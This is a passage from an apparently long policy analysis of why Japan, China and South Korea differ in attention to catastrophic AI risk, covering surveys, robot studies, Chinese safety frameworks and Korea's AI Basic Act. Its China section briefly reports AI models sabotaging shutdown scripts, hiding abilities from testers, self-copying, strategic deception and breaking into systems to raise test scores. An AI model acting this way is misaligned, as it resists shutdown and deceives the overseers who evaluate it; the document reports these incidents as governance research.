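The same rules apply to structural explanations. Australia's plans to regulate AI companies can't count as evidence for the exposure explanation, because the Australian case suggested it, but the response of the next country that suffers a breach could support it. Similarly, a gain that someone names only after a country has signed is not evidence for the middle-power diplomacy explanation.

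### Public opinion within Asia

Japan is the exception to the popular picture of Asia as relaxed about AI, even though people often think of it as robot-loving and the most relaxed of all. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation used the 2024 Ipsos survey of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan, to show that Japanese respondents were pessimistic about AI on most questions. Their answers resembled those in several Western countries. Chinese respondents were far more optimistic, and on some questions so were South Koreans.

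The foundation suggests three causes: pessimism about the economy, low trust in government and business, and little experience of AI. In an OECD comparison, about 19 percent of Japanese employees used AI at work, while the other countries with comparable data ranged from 30 to 55 percent. These causes are mostly structural, although a political scientist might call low trust part of a country's political culture.

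Excitement about AI varies widely among Asian countries. In a newer survey wave, Ipsos (2026) found that AI excites 83 percent of people in China, 79 percent in India, 74 percent in South Korea and 61 percent in Singapore. Most of Singapore's citizens are ethnically Chinese, yet its figure is 22 points below China's and 25 points above Australia's.

Respondents in Japan were less excited about AI than those in these countries, but also less nervous. This may partly be because they seldom agree strongly with any survey statement, which would make them look pessimistic when asked about benefits and calm when asked about fears. The country chart in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) shows Japan among the lowest for agreement with a set of statements about AI, both favourable and unfavourable.

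Subtracting the percentage who are nervous from the percentage who are excited removes some of this habit's effect. Malaysia then scores +18, India +16, Singapore +3 and Australia −31. This ranking is more informative than the raw percentages, but India's sharp rise in nervousness shows how quickly the ranking could change.

Whether South Koreans appear optimistic or pessimistic about AI can also depend on the survey question. In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI describes, more than 60 percent of people in both Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. A year later, only 14 percent of South Koreans told Ipsos that AI would improve the job market, and 55 percent expected it to get worse. Opinion may have soured, but the first question offered a choice between creating and eliminating jobs, while the second asked about the job market as a whole.

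Online polls also tend to reach mostly better-educated, urban people in countries such as India. Pew Research Center avoided much of this problem in 2025 by interviewing people face to face in India and by phone in Japan and South Korea.

None of these surveys measured concern about catastrophic risk. They do test the cultural explanation's assumption that popular feeling shapes government policy, which fails badly in Japan. Nearly 70 percent of respondents in an April 2023 Kyodo poll wanted regulation of AI development, but two years later parliament passed an AI law without penalties. If officials could ignore a majority that large, a public fondness for friendly robots is unlikely to have determined their policies.

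### Comparative studies of robots

Robot studies come closer to testing the popular claim because they directly compare Japanese attitudes with those of other people. MacDorman and colleagues emailed random samples of staff at Osaka University and Indiana University, and 731 people responded. Participants completed a questionnaire and implicit association tests, which measure how fast someone sorts pictures and words. A person who links robots with weapons will sort them faster when both share a key. These tests make it harder to give the answer that seems socially acceptable, although the associations they measure may come from films rather than personal belief.

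The table covers only men because 95 percent of the Japanese participants were men, compared with 52 percent of the Americans. Zero is neutral on every measure except the first.

| Measure | Osaka | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences with robots (average number) | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Preference for robots over people (7-point scale) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots (11-point scale) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
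| Implicit link between robots and pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit link between robots and weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots than the Americans and said they liked them slightly more. The two groups did not differ on the implicit test for pleasantness, and both preferred people. The Americans linked robots with weapons somewhat more strongly, which is the result that best supports the cultural explanation. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that other factors explain why Japan has so many robots better than attitude does. They suggested government policy and economic structure, but also history and religion, so they did not rule culture out. One structural reason is that Japanese companies that bought robots usually retrained their workers instead of dismissing them.

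Diana, Kawahara and colleagues later found a similar result when they compared 669 Japanese and Dutch participants in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022). The Japanese participants reported more positive attitudes to robots, but the implicit tests showed no difference between the two groups.

Other research found Japanese people more worried about robots than the stereotype suggests. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) reported that Japanese participants were significantly more concerned about robots' effect on society than Dutch and Chinese participants. The samples were tiny, and the Chinese participants were living in the Netherlands.

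In a larger follow-up, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave a 14-question scale to 467 people from seven countries. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, though there were only 21 Mexicans. The Japanese ranked third for comfort in interacting with robots, behind the Americans and the British.

About half of the participants, including 81 of the 135 Japanese, came from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The fans were much more positive, so it makes sense to leave them out. The published table for the two groups has its labels scrambled, but only one arrangement reproduces the overall averages. In that arrangement, Japanese non-fans scored 3.17 for worry about robots' social effects, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.25 for German, 2.71 for Chinese and 2.40 for American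 non-fans. With only 54 Japanese, 22 American and 20 Chinese non-fans, the exact order means little, but there is no sign that the Japanese were unworried or that the East Asian participants shared a common attitude.

Some results support a cultural difference. New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025) reproduces the abstract of two studies by Folk, Wu and Heine with 1,659 people. In the first, 675 university students imagined talking to a chatbot. Students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy it more, compared with talking to a person, than students with a European background did. They were also more comfortable with someone else befriending a chatbot. This difference seems real, but it concerns chatbots as companions rather than the dangers of AI.

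### The best replies for culture

Cultural explanations can allow that culture changes and still claim that it has effects of its own. Before 1945 Japan glorified its army, but within a generation much of the public distrusted military power. In *Cultures of Antimilitarism* (1998), Thomas Berger argued that this distrust then restrained Japanese defence policy for decades, even as the country became rich enough to rearm. Under a purely structural theory, a great economic power should have become a great military power sooner.

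But the original change followed a catastrophic defeat and a foreign occupation, and people could observe the new attitude before it restrained anyone. An equivalent argument about AI would need evidence that attitudes in a ministry or a profession changed before policy did. An annual survey of officials would provide it, but nobody seems to have run one.

Another reply is that institutions preserve culture. A ministry that has spent forty years promoting people for not alarming their superiors will keep its habits after the law changes. In Bisin and Verdier's (2024) mathematical model, the culture of a country's elites and citizens can strengthen or weaken the effect of its political institutions, and where a society ends up can depend on where it began. Two countries with the same computing power and the same distance from the labs could therefore settle into different policies, and the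 cultural and structural explanations would both be partly right.

This is probably the strongest argument for culture, but it comes close to making the dispute a matter of definition. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* notes that people often treat culture as all-encompassing. If culture includes laws and ministries, every structural cause is also cultural, and the two explanations can't be compared. Researchers could avoid this problem by looking inside one institution, such as Japan's growing safety institute. Its outside recruits and the officials on loan from ministries share a mandate and a budget, so if only the recruits write about loss of control, the habits people bring with them matter.

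Culture may also shape how a government responds to an outside shock, regardless of what determines the timing. *American Exceptionalism and Social Security* (2009) argues that cultural and structural causes complement each other because they explain different aspects of the same policy. Japan's preference for guidance and consultation would fit this view, as would Elkins and Simeon's idea of a limited range of options.

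The form of a country's AI policy should count as evidence of culture only if it differs from what other countries in the same position chose, and if someone predicted it. Relying on existing regulators and proposing no new AI law, for example, is weak evidence of sontaku (the Japanese practice of anticipating a superior's unspoken wishes), because Britain's 2023 white paper on AI took the same approach without that influence.

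### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in the table are specific enough that evidence from a single country could contradict them. Exposure and proximity have separate rows because they predict different countries and dates.

| Explanation | Who takes up catastrophic risk | When | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, strong version | Countries without friendly-robot stories or similar traditions; Japan stays slow even with more models and money | Over a generation, as people with other beliefs reach senior posts | Mostly familiar work on trust and companionship |
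| Culture, moderate version | Any country after a shock, but later where deference and dislike of speculation are strong | Months or years after similar countries, or quickly once a senior leader speaks | Guidance, consultation and information-gathering; research on coexistence |
| Proximity | Countries with frontier models, staff or early access | As their own companies approach the frontier | Tests of the most capable models |
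| Exposure | Countries that suffer a serious incident or lose access to a foreign model | Within months of the event | Regulation after an intrusion; home-grown models after a loss of access |
| Effective-altruist money and networks | Cities with funded groups and training programmes | After the first large grants | Full-time research on loss of control, and advice to officials |
| Catch-up economics | Followers whose rivals accept the same rules | When a remedy appears that doesn't limit their own models | Testing and export standards, with resistance to limits at home |
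| Middle-power diplomacy | States that hope to host, draft or gain access | Before a summit or when a great power leaves a gap, with less interest afterwards | Declarations, shared test methods and few binding duties |

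## China's growing attention to frontier risk

China has many of the traits that writers use to explain East Asian calm about AI. It has Buddhist and Confucian traditions, its public is among the most excited in the world about the technology, and most of the Chinese respondents surveyed by Ge and colleagues wanted an AI with autonomy. But unlike Japan or India, China builds models near the frontier. Zhou Li (2026) noted that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked fourth among 189 models compared by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If these traditions and public attitudes keep catastrophic risk off the agenda, Chinese officials should have said as little about it as Japanese officials.

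### From the stop button to self-improving AI

Chinese scientists and officials were discussing frontier risk before the Bletchley Park summit. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi warned members of a risk of human extinction, and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes Zhang's quotation. MIRI is an American institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, so it has a reason to collect encouraging statements.

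China signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. By then Chinese and foreign scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, had begun a series of dialogues on AI safety. They met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, among them copying itself without approval, seeking power and deceiving its makers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised through an industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and support research on frontier safety.

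In July 2025 the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan was written for foreign as well as domestic governments, and its language on danger is mild. It mentions misuse and data security, and proposes risk categories, testing and shared information on threats. The same month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is far more specific. Under it, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

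The most useful documents for tracking official thinking are the AI safety frameworks published every September since 2024 by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator. The 2024 version already mentioned AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the 2025 version showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on controlling information. It also added preventing loss of control as a governing principle.

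TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. A separate box describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside systems to raise their test scores. The framework proposes that experts study shared guidelines for catastrophic risk. It also calls innovation the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks.

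None of this binds companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. An expert quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators make spot checks.

An AI law may follow. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. The news site ifeng reported that developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and software flaws, while transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision, would lighten the burden. But Wang gave no date in that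 account, and the cabinet had already put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

| Text | Main frontier hazards | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Industry commitments, December 2024 | Frontier risks in general | Voluntary testing, safety teams and research |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse | None; governments explore testing and risk categories |
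| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Voluntary; stronger safeguards or a halt when a model crosses a line |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Abuse of open models, loss of control | Voluntary guidance for each stage of development |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Self-improvement, resisting shutdown, deceiving testers, autonomous cyberattacks | Voluntary guidance that regulators may use |
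| Planning agency's pledge, November 2026 | None by name | A promised law and disclosure of incidents |

Framework 3.0 scores 2 for hazards, 2 for severity and 1 for duties on the scale applied earlier to guidance from Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. Only one of those earlier texts scored 2 for severity, and it borrowed its language from a G7 code, whereas China's committee chose its own language about catastrophe and human survival.

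### Xi Jinping on human control

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. MIRI quotes him calling for better measures to "forestall loss of control". The South Korean newspaper 전자신문 reported that he raised the subject again at the White House on 24 September, while President Trump wanted to leave AI policy as it was.

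The phrase about human control is much older than these speeches. A committee of experts under China's science ministry used the same words in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the government repeated them in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. A count of the phrase would show hardly any change in five years, but the country's leader now uses it in major speeches, and official texts now describe specific ways in which control could fail.

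### The essay in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan (2026). It contains the bluntest official language on frontier risk so far. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

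*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also advises caution, because some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

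Eleven days later the journal's website ran a shorter version, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*, which kept the passage about human survival, so the warning doesn't look like one writer's slip. The remedies, which the shorter version left out, are the essay's weakest part because they are not urgent enough for a literal threat to human survival. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust on less sensitive subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Qing Yuan also supports keeping AI under human control and setting firm red lines, but does not propose slowing down, and criticises export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the UN.

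### Proximity

Official Chinese concern about frontier risk began while Chinese companies were still clearly behind. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) described the shift five months before DeepSeek released R1, and the first TC260 framework followed in September 2024. This timing is evidence against proximity to the frontier as the explanation. If proximity explained the concern, official texts should have become more alarmed as Chinese models approached the frontier, most obviously in January 2025, when R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

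Proximity fits the events of 2026 better. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the 2026 Five-Year Plan treats artificial general intelligence as a separate goal from general-purpose large models. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A government whose companies are trying to build self-improving AI has an obvious reason to ask where it might lead, and TC260 raised that question in September 2026.

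However, the incidents in the committee's box appear to involve American models. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, and the break-in to raise test scores matches OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The site ifeng also introduced the planning agency's pledge by describing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese officials could read about these incidents from anywhere, so they are better evidence for exposure to other countries' models than for proximity.

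Being close behind the frontier can also make a company less worried about risk. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the economist Martin Chorzempa as saying that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to use the alignment work that American labs have done. If the Chinese labs are right, they can leave the hardest safety research to others as long as they stay a few months behind.

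### Political control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official texts use it for everything from leaked data to threats against the Party. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, warned in 2025 against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI were converging. The Party wants to control what people read, and it may see an uncontrollable model as another threat to its rule.

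This would explain which rules became binding first. China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, and require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The guidance on self-copying or deceptive models is still optional for companies. The security services have also become involved. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wanted to quickly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks.

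The Party's desire for political control probably explains why the state was ready to regulate AI early, and why officials would readily take seriously the idea of a machine that disobeys. But the Party wanted control as much in 2021 as in 2026, so this desire doesn't explain why such machines entered the official frameworks in 2024 and became so prominent two years later. Censorship also gives officials little reason to write about models that improve themselves or pretend to be weak in tests.

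### Diplomatic positioning

China often issues statements about AI close to international events. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, and China released its 2025 Action Plan three days after an American one. The *Qiushi* essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

Some of this timing is coincidence. *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month, so an issue was bound to appear within about two weeks before the meeting. TC260 publishes its framework during the annual cybersecurity week, and version 3.0, which came out two days after Amodei's call to slow down, could not have been written in that time.

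A better test is to compare texts for different audiences, because if the concern were mainly for show, the strongest warnings should be in texts for foreigners. The Action Plan was written for foreigners and is mild, while the warning about human survival appeared in a Chinese-language essay in a journal that party officials read. This is the best evidence against the diplomatic explanation, although the essay also serves a diplomatic purpose by promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China established in Shanghai in 2026.

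China's reaction to Amodei's proposed slowdown shows the limits of its concern. State media complained of containment, and *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering". The catch-up logic predicts this response from a country in second place. Less than two weeks later, China and the United States agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which requires anyone to slow down. The foreign ministry was replying to Amodei, so its remark doesn't explain why China is missing from the Norwegian and Finnish call of 21 September.

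### Scientists and their ideas

Scientists and other thinkers help to frame Chinese policy, so it does not all come from Xi. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls them the "world of ideas", a phrase borrowed from Sheehan. If these thinkers brought catastrophic risk to officials' attention, the same hazards should appear first in the scientists' statements and some months later in official texts.

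Scientists' concerns about catastrophic AI risk have appeared in Chinese official documents and state media. The red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 covered AI that copies itself and AI that seeks power, and TC260's first framework listed both hazards six months later. Zeng spoke about extinction at the same UN meeting where China's ambassador asked for a stop button. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng about why superintelligence was drawing global attention. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that the 2025 framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025).

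This route did not need effective-altruist donors, because many of the scientists already had state jobs. But similar wording doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the drafters, who could have taken the same hazards from the Bletchley Park discussions or from foreign companies' reports. Officials also choose which scientists to publish, so Zeng's appearance in *People's Daily* may be a result of official interest rather than its cause.

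Chinese experts are also divided on frontier risk. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Officials seem to lean the same way. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable.

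Based on timing alone, the spread of ideas best explains why loss of control appeared in official texts by 2024, and the incidents of 2026 best explain why the warnings became much stronger. China's own progress probably helped strengthen the warnings, but it came too late to have caused the first ones.

### What a defender of culture could reply

China's growing attention to frontier risk is evidence against attributing low concern to a general East Asian attitude, since the experiments behind that claim largely studied Chinese respondents. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on something specifically Japanese. A culturalist could reasonably answer that China is a one-party state with a Marxist ideology, and that it lacks Japan's Shinto priests and decades of comics about friendly robots.

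A party journal is not evidence of what ordinary people think. Chinese people are probably as relaxed about AI as the surveys suggest, while a few officials and scientists worry. But if official texts can include warnings of extinction in a country so excited about AI, then public enthusiasm doesn't stop a government from raising catastrophic risk.

Culture might instead explain American alarm. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the science fiction Western developers read when young had deeply shaped them. Sheehan said in the same article that Americans fit every incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If culture does explain the alarm, researchers should instead ask why some people in San Francisco were worried so early. But the novels Schneider had in mind were about a utopia after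 AGI, which would more naturally explain ambition than fear.

Qing Yuan's essay also uses values to explain disagreements over AI, but it contrasts rich Western countries, which start from individual rights, with developing countries, which care more about a fair chance to develop. On that account, China belongs with India and Brazil rather than Japan.

### What developers test

The sceptical objection is harder to answer. Chinese institutions may have learned to write about loss of control without doing much to prevent it.

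The best evidence against this comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops models itself. In July 2025 it tested a range of recent Chinese and foreign models against its own framework. None crossed a red line. The framework also has a lower threshold, the yellow line, which calls for added safeguards. The lab could not rule out that most of the models had crossed it on biological and chemical weapons, and some reasoning models did cross it on self-copying or strategic deception. The lab tested seriously for catastrophic risk and published results that were not entirely reassuring, but it cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba add the safeguards.

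DeepSeek's own published tests were narrower. Its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation based on six public benchmarks. These mostly measured bias and whether the model refused harmful requests, and did not test whether it would deceive testers or resist being shut down. Without extra filters, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In a comparison of seven companies that summer, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu got failing grades, but the American companies Meta and xAI did not report substantial testing either. The institute cautioned that its grades reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies, partly because the state already regulates them.

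State testing has a similar gap. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In July 2026 the authorities were building a national benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns the benchmark addresses. A benchmark like that would detect very little of what TC260 warned about two months later.

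The gap is widest for open models. Zhou Li reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, while Zhipu let anyone download GLM-5.3. TC260's drafters warn that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. Yet when the planning agency promised new safety rules in November, it also promised to keep encouraging openness.

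Beijing could still change course. ChinaTalk noted a Reuters report in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Chinese companies would lose customers under such limits, but the limits might also be meant to keep technology from rivals, which was one aim of the American order in June. It would be much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophic risk if a regulator stopped a Chinese company from releasing a model inside China because the model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

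## South Korea: from industrial promotion to frontier safety institutions

South Korea has passed a law with safety duties for the most powerful AI models, which China has only promised to do. When the law took effect in January 2026, however, the government believed that no model anywhere met the conditions for those duties to apply. Less than nine months later, it announced plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a frontier model of its own.

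South Korea set up its main safety institutions before the shocks of 2026 and made its largest commitment to frontier development after them. This order of events helps in comparing the explanations.

| Date | Safety rules and institutions | Model development and outside events |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; the president announces a safety institute | |
| November 2024 | The institute opens | |
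| December 2024 | Parliament passes the AI Basic Act | |
| August 2025 | | The government picks five teams to build national foundation models |
| December 2025 | The institute publishes its first test of a Korean model | |
| January 2026 | The Act takes effect | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic previews Claude Mythos |
| June 2026 | The institute signs an agreement with OpenAI; members of parliament begin filing nine amendment bills | The United States cuts foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models |
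| July 2026 | | The science minister announces a security model |
| October 2026 | The president's AI council backs stronger testing | The council rejects a slowdown; the government announces the frontier project |
| November 2026 | The council sets up a task force on superintelligence | |

### The Seoul summit and the institute

South Korea had agreed at Bletchley Park to co-host a smaller follow-up meeting with Britain. The meeting took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies, including Samsung and Naver, promised to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Naver published its framework the next month and listed loss of control as one of its two main concerns.

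President Yoon Suk Yeol announced a South Korean safety institute at the summit. Ministers there named two kinds of severe risk: AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment*, which describes its mandate, gives the same two examples of risks that need managing at the national level. It also repeats the ministers' list of ways AI could evade oversight, which includes bypassing safeguards, deceiving people and replicating itself without human consent. The institute attributes these examples to "global discussions", and its officials very probably took them from the summit text.

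The most alarming items in the institute's mandate came from diplomacy. In 2024, no Korean company was close to building a model that posed such risks, and no AI system had attacked a Korean ministry.

### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which combined 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's policy database. President Yoon had tried to impose martial law three weeks earlier, and parliament had already impeached him. The crisis left little room for developing new ideas about AI, and much of the law predated it. A parliamentary subcommittee had approved an earlier bill to promote the AI industry in February 2023, months before the Bletchley Park summit. Lee Jae Myung, from the rival party, became president in June 2025 and kept the law.

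The Act has separate rules for three kinds of AI. Companies have to label content from generative AI, and they have to manage risks and provide human oversight for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy and transport. The third category, high-performance AI, is the one that matters for catastrophic risk. According to Newsis, a Korean news agency, a system belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

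- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it could pose a grave risk to people's basic rights.

Developers of such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks, and monitor it continuously. The Act's article on these duties doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, so developers can largely decide which risks to look for.

The science ministry said in January 2026 that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Yet Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times the computing threshold. The ministry must have doubted such estimates or decided that Grok 4 failed one of the other two conditions, both of which leave it a lot of discretion.

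The threshold of 10^26 operations was out of reach for Korean companies. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government's support for each domestic developer was equivalent to about 500 to 735 GPUs. A team with 700 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each capable of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, would have to train a single model for about five years to reach the threshold if it used 40 percent of that capacity.

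The penalties are light too. A company that breaks the rules first gets an order to correct the problem, and it faces a fine only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), while the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. The South Korean government also promised not to investigate or punish companies for at least a year, and it may extend this grace period depending on international standards and market conditions.

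South Korea's duties for frontier models came after the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, although officials called the Korean duties a world first. The EU rules also have a lower threshold, presuming extra risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure.

### The Act as industrial policy

Many people in South Korea, including some of the Act's supporters, see it mainly as industrial policy. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that lawmakers themselves describe 80 to 90 percent of the law as promotion. The ministry told reporters that the law was primarily for fostering growth. The Act provides support for research, data, training, start-ups and expansion abroad, and its safety duties take up a small part of the text.

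Korean businesses still found the Act burdensome. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98 percent of 101 AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply. One lawmaker had proposed delaying the law until 2029. Civil society groups, by contrast, argued that the Act requires assessments and paperwork without ensuring that the resulting systems are safe, and that it does little for victims of AI-enabled fraud or impersonation.

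The amendments that have advanced furthest also support the industrial reading. The business newspaper Edaily reported that, under changes in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have difficulty using AI are to receive help. ZDNet Korea reported that in October the cabinet cleared another amendment, due to take effect in April 2027, that requires government-funded projects to share their training data through a public hub.

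Industrial policy alone doesn't explain why the Act includes a duty for frontier models. The duty was easy to include because it applied to nobody at the time, and it gave officials a world first to announce. The government could make it stricter later without a vote in parliament, because the 10^26 threshold is in an enforcement decree that the cabinet can change. The Act also gave the safety institute a legal basis, so the institute no longer depended on the support of the president who had announced it.

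### Tests after release

The institute's first published evaluation of a Korean model came at the end of December 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. It covered Kanana Essence 1.5 from the internet company Kakao, which was not one of the five teams in the government's national foundation model project.

That project started in August 2025 with about 200 billion won for chips, data and staff, according to The Korea Times (2025). The government planned to eliminate teams in successive rounds until two were left, and wanted theirs to reach about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models. By August 2026 the remaining candidates were Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Motif Technologies.

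Safety was not a separate scoring category in that round. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for users' opinions. The judges did credit LG for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, but a team could reach the next round without the safety institute's approval. Motif had the highest score of the four on a widely used performance index and still lost, mainly because users liked its model less.

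By 6 August the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all of them already on the market, and had tested some for hacking ability. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korean officials had no legal channel for receiving unreleased models. Five American companies were already giving the US government early access to their models. Britain's institute had tested an OpenAI model before its release on a simulated company network, where the model completed a 32-stage attack in two out of ten attempts.

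The science ministry replied that South Korea stood out for publishing its results, and that governments elsewhere rarely evaluated commercial models in public. This defence is weak because Britain had also published a report on its test. Publishing results after release helps customers choose a product, but it can't stop anyone from downloading a dangerous open model that is already on thousands of computers.

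The institute's agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 didn't solve this problem. Digital Today reports that the two sides will share evaluation methods for high-risk fields and develop tests suited to the Korean language and society. The announced terms do not cover access before release, and the partners left the specific tasks and schedule for later. The agreement was OpenAI's fourth of this kind, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. It extended a broader deal between the company and the ministry from October 2025, so the relationship predates the shocks of 2026.

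Other work at the institute also began before those shocks. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), a forecast report published in February, included a scenario in which the world splits into rival blocs and AI safety becomes mainly a matter of security. In March the institute published an official Korean translation of the first International AI Safety Report, with Korean examples added, and said it would translate the second edition too. Translating a long report on frontier risk brings a government little money or prestige, so the translation is some evidence that people at the institute care about the subject.

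### The security model and the nine bills

Officials date the change in mood to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. The American order followed in June. On 20 July Bae announced that the government would develop a security model for the public sector by the end of the year (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Engineers would further train existing Korean models on security data and examples of software flaws.

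Bae also said of frontier models, "They're almost like nuclear weapons". He was describing governments' growing wish to control who gets the best models, not warning of catastrophe, and his remedy was for South Korea to have its own. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and the government's security model will almost certainly be too small to trigger the Act's duties for high-performance AI.

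Members of parliament responded as well. Between 22 June and 3 August they filed nine bills to amend the Act, which 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, surveyed. Three were about security:

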